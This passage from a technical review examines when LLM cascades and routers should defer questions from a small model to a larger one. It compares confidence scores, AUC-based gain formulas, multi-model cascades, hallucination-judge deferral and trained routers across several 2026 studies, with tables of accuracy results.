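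Cutting the samples from ten to five hardly changed the AUC. With five samples, deferring 55% of problems cost 11.6 units and gave 52.0% accuracy, slightly cheaper and more accurate than the large model alone. With three samples, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.79. Token probabilities come with the first answer and need no extra samples, so they may still be the better choice even if they are a weaker signal.

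### Is the larger model better where confidence is low?

A threshold is optimal if the larger model's advantage grows as the small model's confidence falls. The accuracies that Pishehvar and colleagues report show how often deferral could help with their Gemma-3 models:

| Who is right | Arithmetic | GSM8K | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 36% | 28% | 12% |
| Only the large model | 29% | 20% | 16% |
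| Only the small model | 2% | 9% | 0% |
| Neither model | 32% | 43% | 72% |

(PopQA asks about obscure people and things, and its figures come from a small trial.)

The large model is rarely worse than the small one, which should favour a threshold. But a threshold tends to waste deferrals on the many questions that neither model answers correctly, as it did in the experiments with noisy labels. *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) proposes declining to answer such questions or asking the user to clarify them.

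Pishehvar and colleagues consider PopQA unsuitable for testing deferral, partly because even a perfect deferral rule couldn't beat the large model's accuracy. But they overlook that such a rule would match that accuracy while calling the large model on only 16% of questions, the ones it gets right and the small model gets wrong.

Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, derives a formula that shows why detecting the small model's errors isn't enough. For two models, the average gain in accuracy over random deferral, across all deferral rates, is

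a(1 − a)(A − ½) − b(1 − b)(B − ½)

Here a and b are the accuracies of the small and large models. A is the AUC of the small model's confidence score for separating that model's right answers from its wrong ones, and B is the AUC of the same score for separating the large model's right answers from its wrong ones. If the score reflects only how hard a question is for both models, A and B are both high, and the second term cancels much of the first.

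The GSM8K figures give a gain of 0.087 − 0.035, or 5.2 percentage points, which is close to the published average gain of about 5 points over random deferral. On the arithmetic problems, A was nearly as high, but B rose from 0.64 to about 0.72, and the formula gives a gain of only 3 to 4 points.

### Are more than two models worthwhile?

Bouchard also tested cascades built from a pool of eight models, from Llama 3.1-8B to GPT-4o, on five benchmarks with nine confidence scores. For each budget, he chose the models and cutoffs using half of the questions and measured accuracy on the other half. Cascades of up to two models were 2.1 to 8.2 points more accurate on average than the best single model within the same budget. Allowing more than two models failed to improve accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points.

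Overfitting is part of the reason, because longer cascades have more cutoffs to choose. The scores also limit what a third model can add. Bouchard simulated scores that detected each model's errors with an AUC of 0.9, compared with 0.63 to 0.80 for the real scores. When the simulated scores depended only on whether the current model was right, allowing a third model added 0.44 to 1.07 points on four of the five benchmarks.

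Those gains disappeared when the scores also reflected how many of the other models failed the question, even though the AUC for detecting the current model's errors was still 0.9. On the mathematics benchmark, the first model's average gain over random deferral fell from 3.9 points to −1.1. A score that detects a model's errors very well can therefore still do worse than random deferral when used to choose which questions to defer.

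These cascades maximise average accuracy within a budget. According to *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, deferral rules alone don't provide a statistical check on the errors among the answers each model keeps.

### When more deferral lowers accuracy

Cascades usually run from the weakest model to the strongest. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reversed the order to test whether weaker models could help a stronger one with cases it was unsure about. The models in the study choose between fixed verdicts and return a probability for each, so their confidence is as easy to read as a classifier's. The task was to decide whether a text contained a particular type of error.

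For each type, the most accurate of three models judged every text and deferred its least confident verdicts to the second, which could defer to the third. The researchers tried deferral rates from 0% to 50% at each of the first two stages. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on texts with and without the error:

| Type of error | Best deferral rate for the first model | Gain over the first model alone |
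|---|---|---|
| Contradicts known facts | 30% | 3.3 points |
| Makes unsupported claims | 20% | 1.9 points |
| Conflicts with the source | 20% | 1.9 points |
| Breaks the instructions | 10% | 0.7 points |
| Contradicts itself | 0% | None |

The gain of 0.7 points could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues picked the best deferral rates on the same texts they used for testing, but choosing them on separate texts reduced accuracy by at most about half a point. For the first three types, deferring much more than the best rate lowered accuracy again, while for texts that contradict themselves, any deferral lowered it.

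A weaker expert helps only where the first model is very unsure. At higher deferral rates, the first model also defers decisions that it is more likely than the expert to get right.

A likely reason self-contradictions were different is that the models tended to make the same mistakes on them, so a second opinion rarely corrected the first. The quality of the confidence scores doesn't explain the difference, because on average the models' confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones equally well for self-contradictions and factual contradictions (AUC 0.70 for both).

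### Thresholds against trained routers

A router chooses a model from the question alone, before any model answers. This avoids running the small model on deferred questions, but the router can't use that model's answer in its decision. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared ten methods on 21 datasets with 33 models and found that several recent routers, including commercial ones, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. According to *The Routing Plateau* (2026), other researchers have found that trained routers tend to choose the same few models, and that picking the model that did best on similar past questions works just as well.

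Such benchmarks mostly compare routers with one another. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite more direct evidence, a 2024 study by Ramirez, Birch and Titov that found simple confidence measures could compete with trained routers in sending hard questions to stronger models.

Learned rules that use the small model's answer have a mixed record too. Gupta and colleagues trained one on the token probabilities and called it the most consistent method. It did better than the summed logarithms on nine of their 17 datasets but worse on six. In another experiment that Pishehvar and colleagues describe, a classifier trained on the small model's internal activity raised the AUC for predicting when deferral would help from 0.73 to 0.90, but the test had only 26 questions.

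Bouchard's results suggest that a rule's training target matters more than whether the rule is trained at all. The table shows how many percentage points a two-model cascade gains over the best single model. The free score measures how concentrated the model's token probabilities are, averaged over its answer. Both learned scores use the same numerical summary of the question and answer.

| Benchmark | Free score | Learned: is this model right? | Learned: will the next model do better? |
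|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.93 | 2.33 | 2.30 |
| TriviaQA | 5.72 | 5.27 | 7.20 |
| MATH | 2.80 | 2.13 | 3.46 |
| SimpleQA | 8.22 | 6.18 | 7.60 |
| LiveCodeBench | 7.01 | 4.65 | 7.32 |

The score trained to predict the current model's errors did worse than the free score on all five benchmarks. Training it to predict the next model's advantage instead added 1.3 to 2.7 points on four of them, and it then beat the free score on three. Diff-01, which did well with specialist image classifiers, uses the same target.

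Learning that target normally requires correct answers for the training questions. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing*, avoid this by treating the large model's own answers as a stand-in for the truth. Their score is

P(large model disagrees with the small model's answer) − P(large model disagrees with itself)

Suppose the large model gives one answer 90% of the time and a second answer 10% of the time, and the small model gave the second. The large model's answer differs from the small model's 90% of the time, and two answers sampled from the large model differ from each other 18% of the time, so the score is 0.90 − 0.18 = 0.72. If the large model spreads its answers evenly over ten options, including the small model's, both rates are 90%, so the score is zero and deferring would only replace one guess with another.

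The researchers sample both models in advance and train predictors of the two probabilities, so the system can decide whether to defer without running the large model. At deferral rates up to 40%, the ideal version of this score beat even the true probability that the small model was wrong. The trained version beat semantic entropy and agreement among samples on mathematics, database queries and programming.

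The method depends on the large model being reliable. Subtracting the large model's disagreement with itself clearly helped in an online shopping task, where that model performed well, but made no significant difference in a software-tool task, where it performed poorly. If the large model confidently repeats a wrong answer, the score counts the small model's correct answer as an error and favors deferring.
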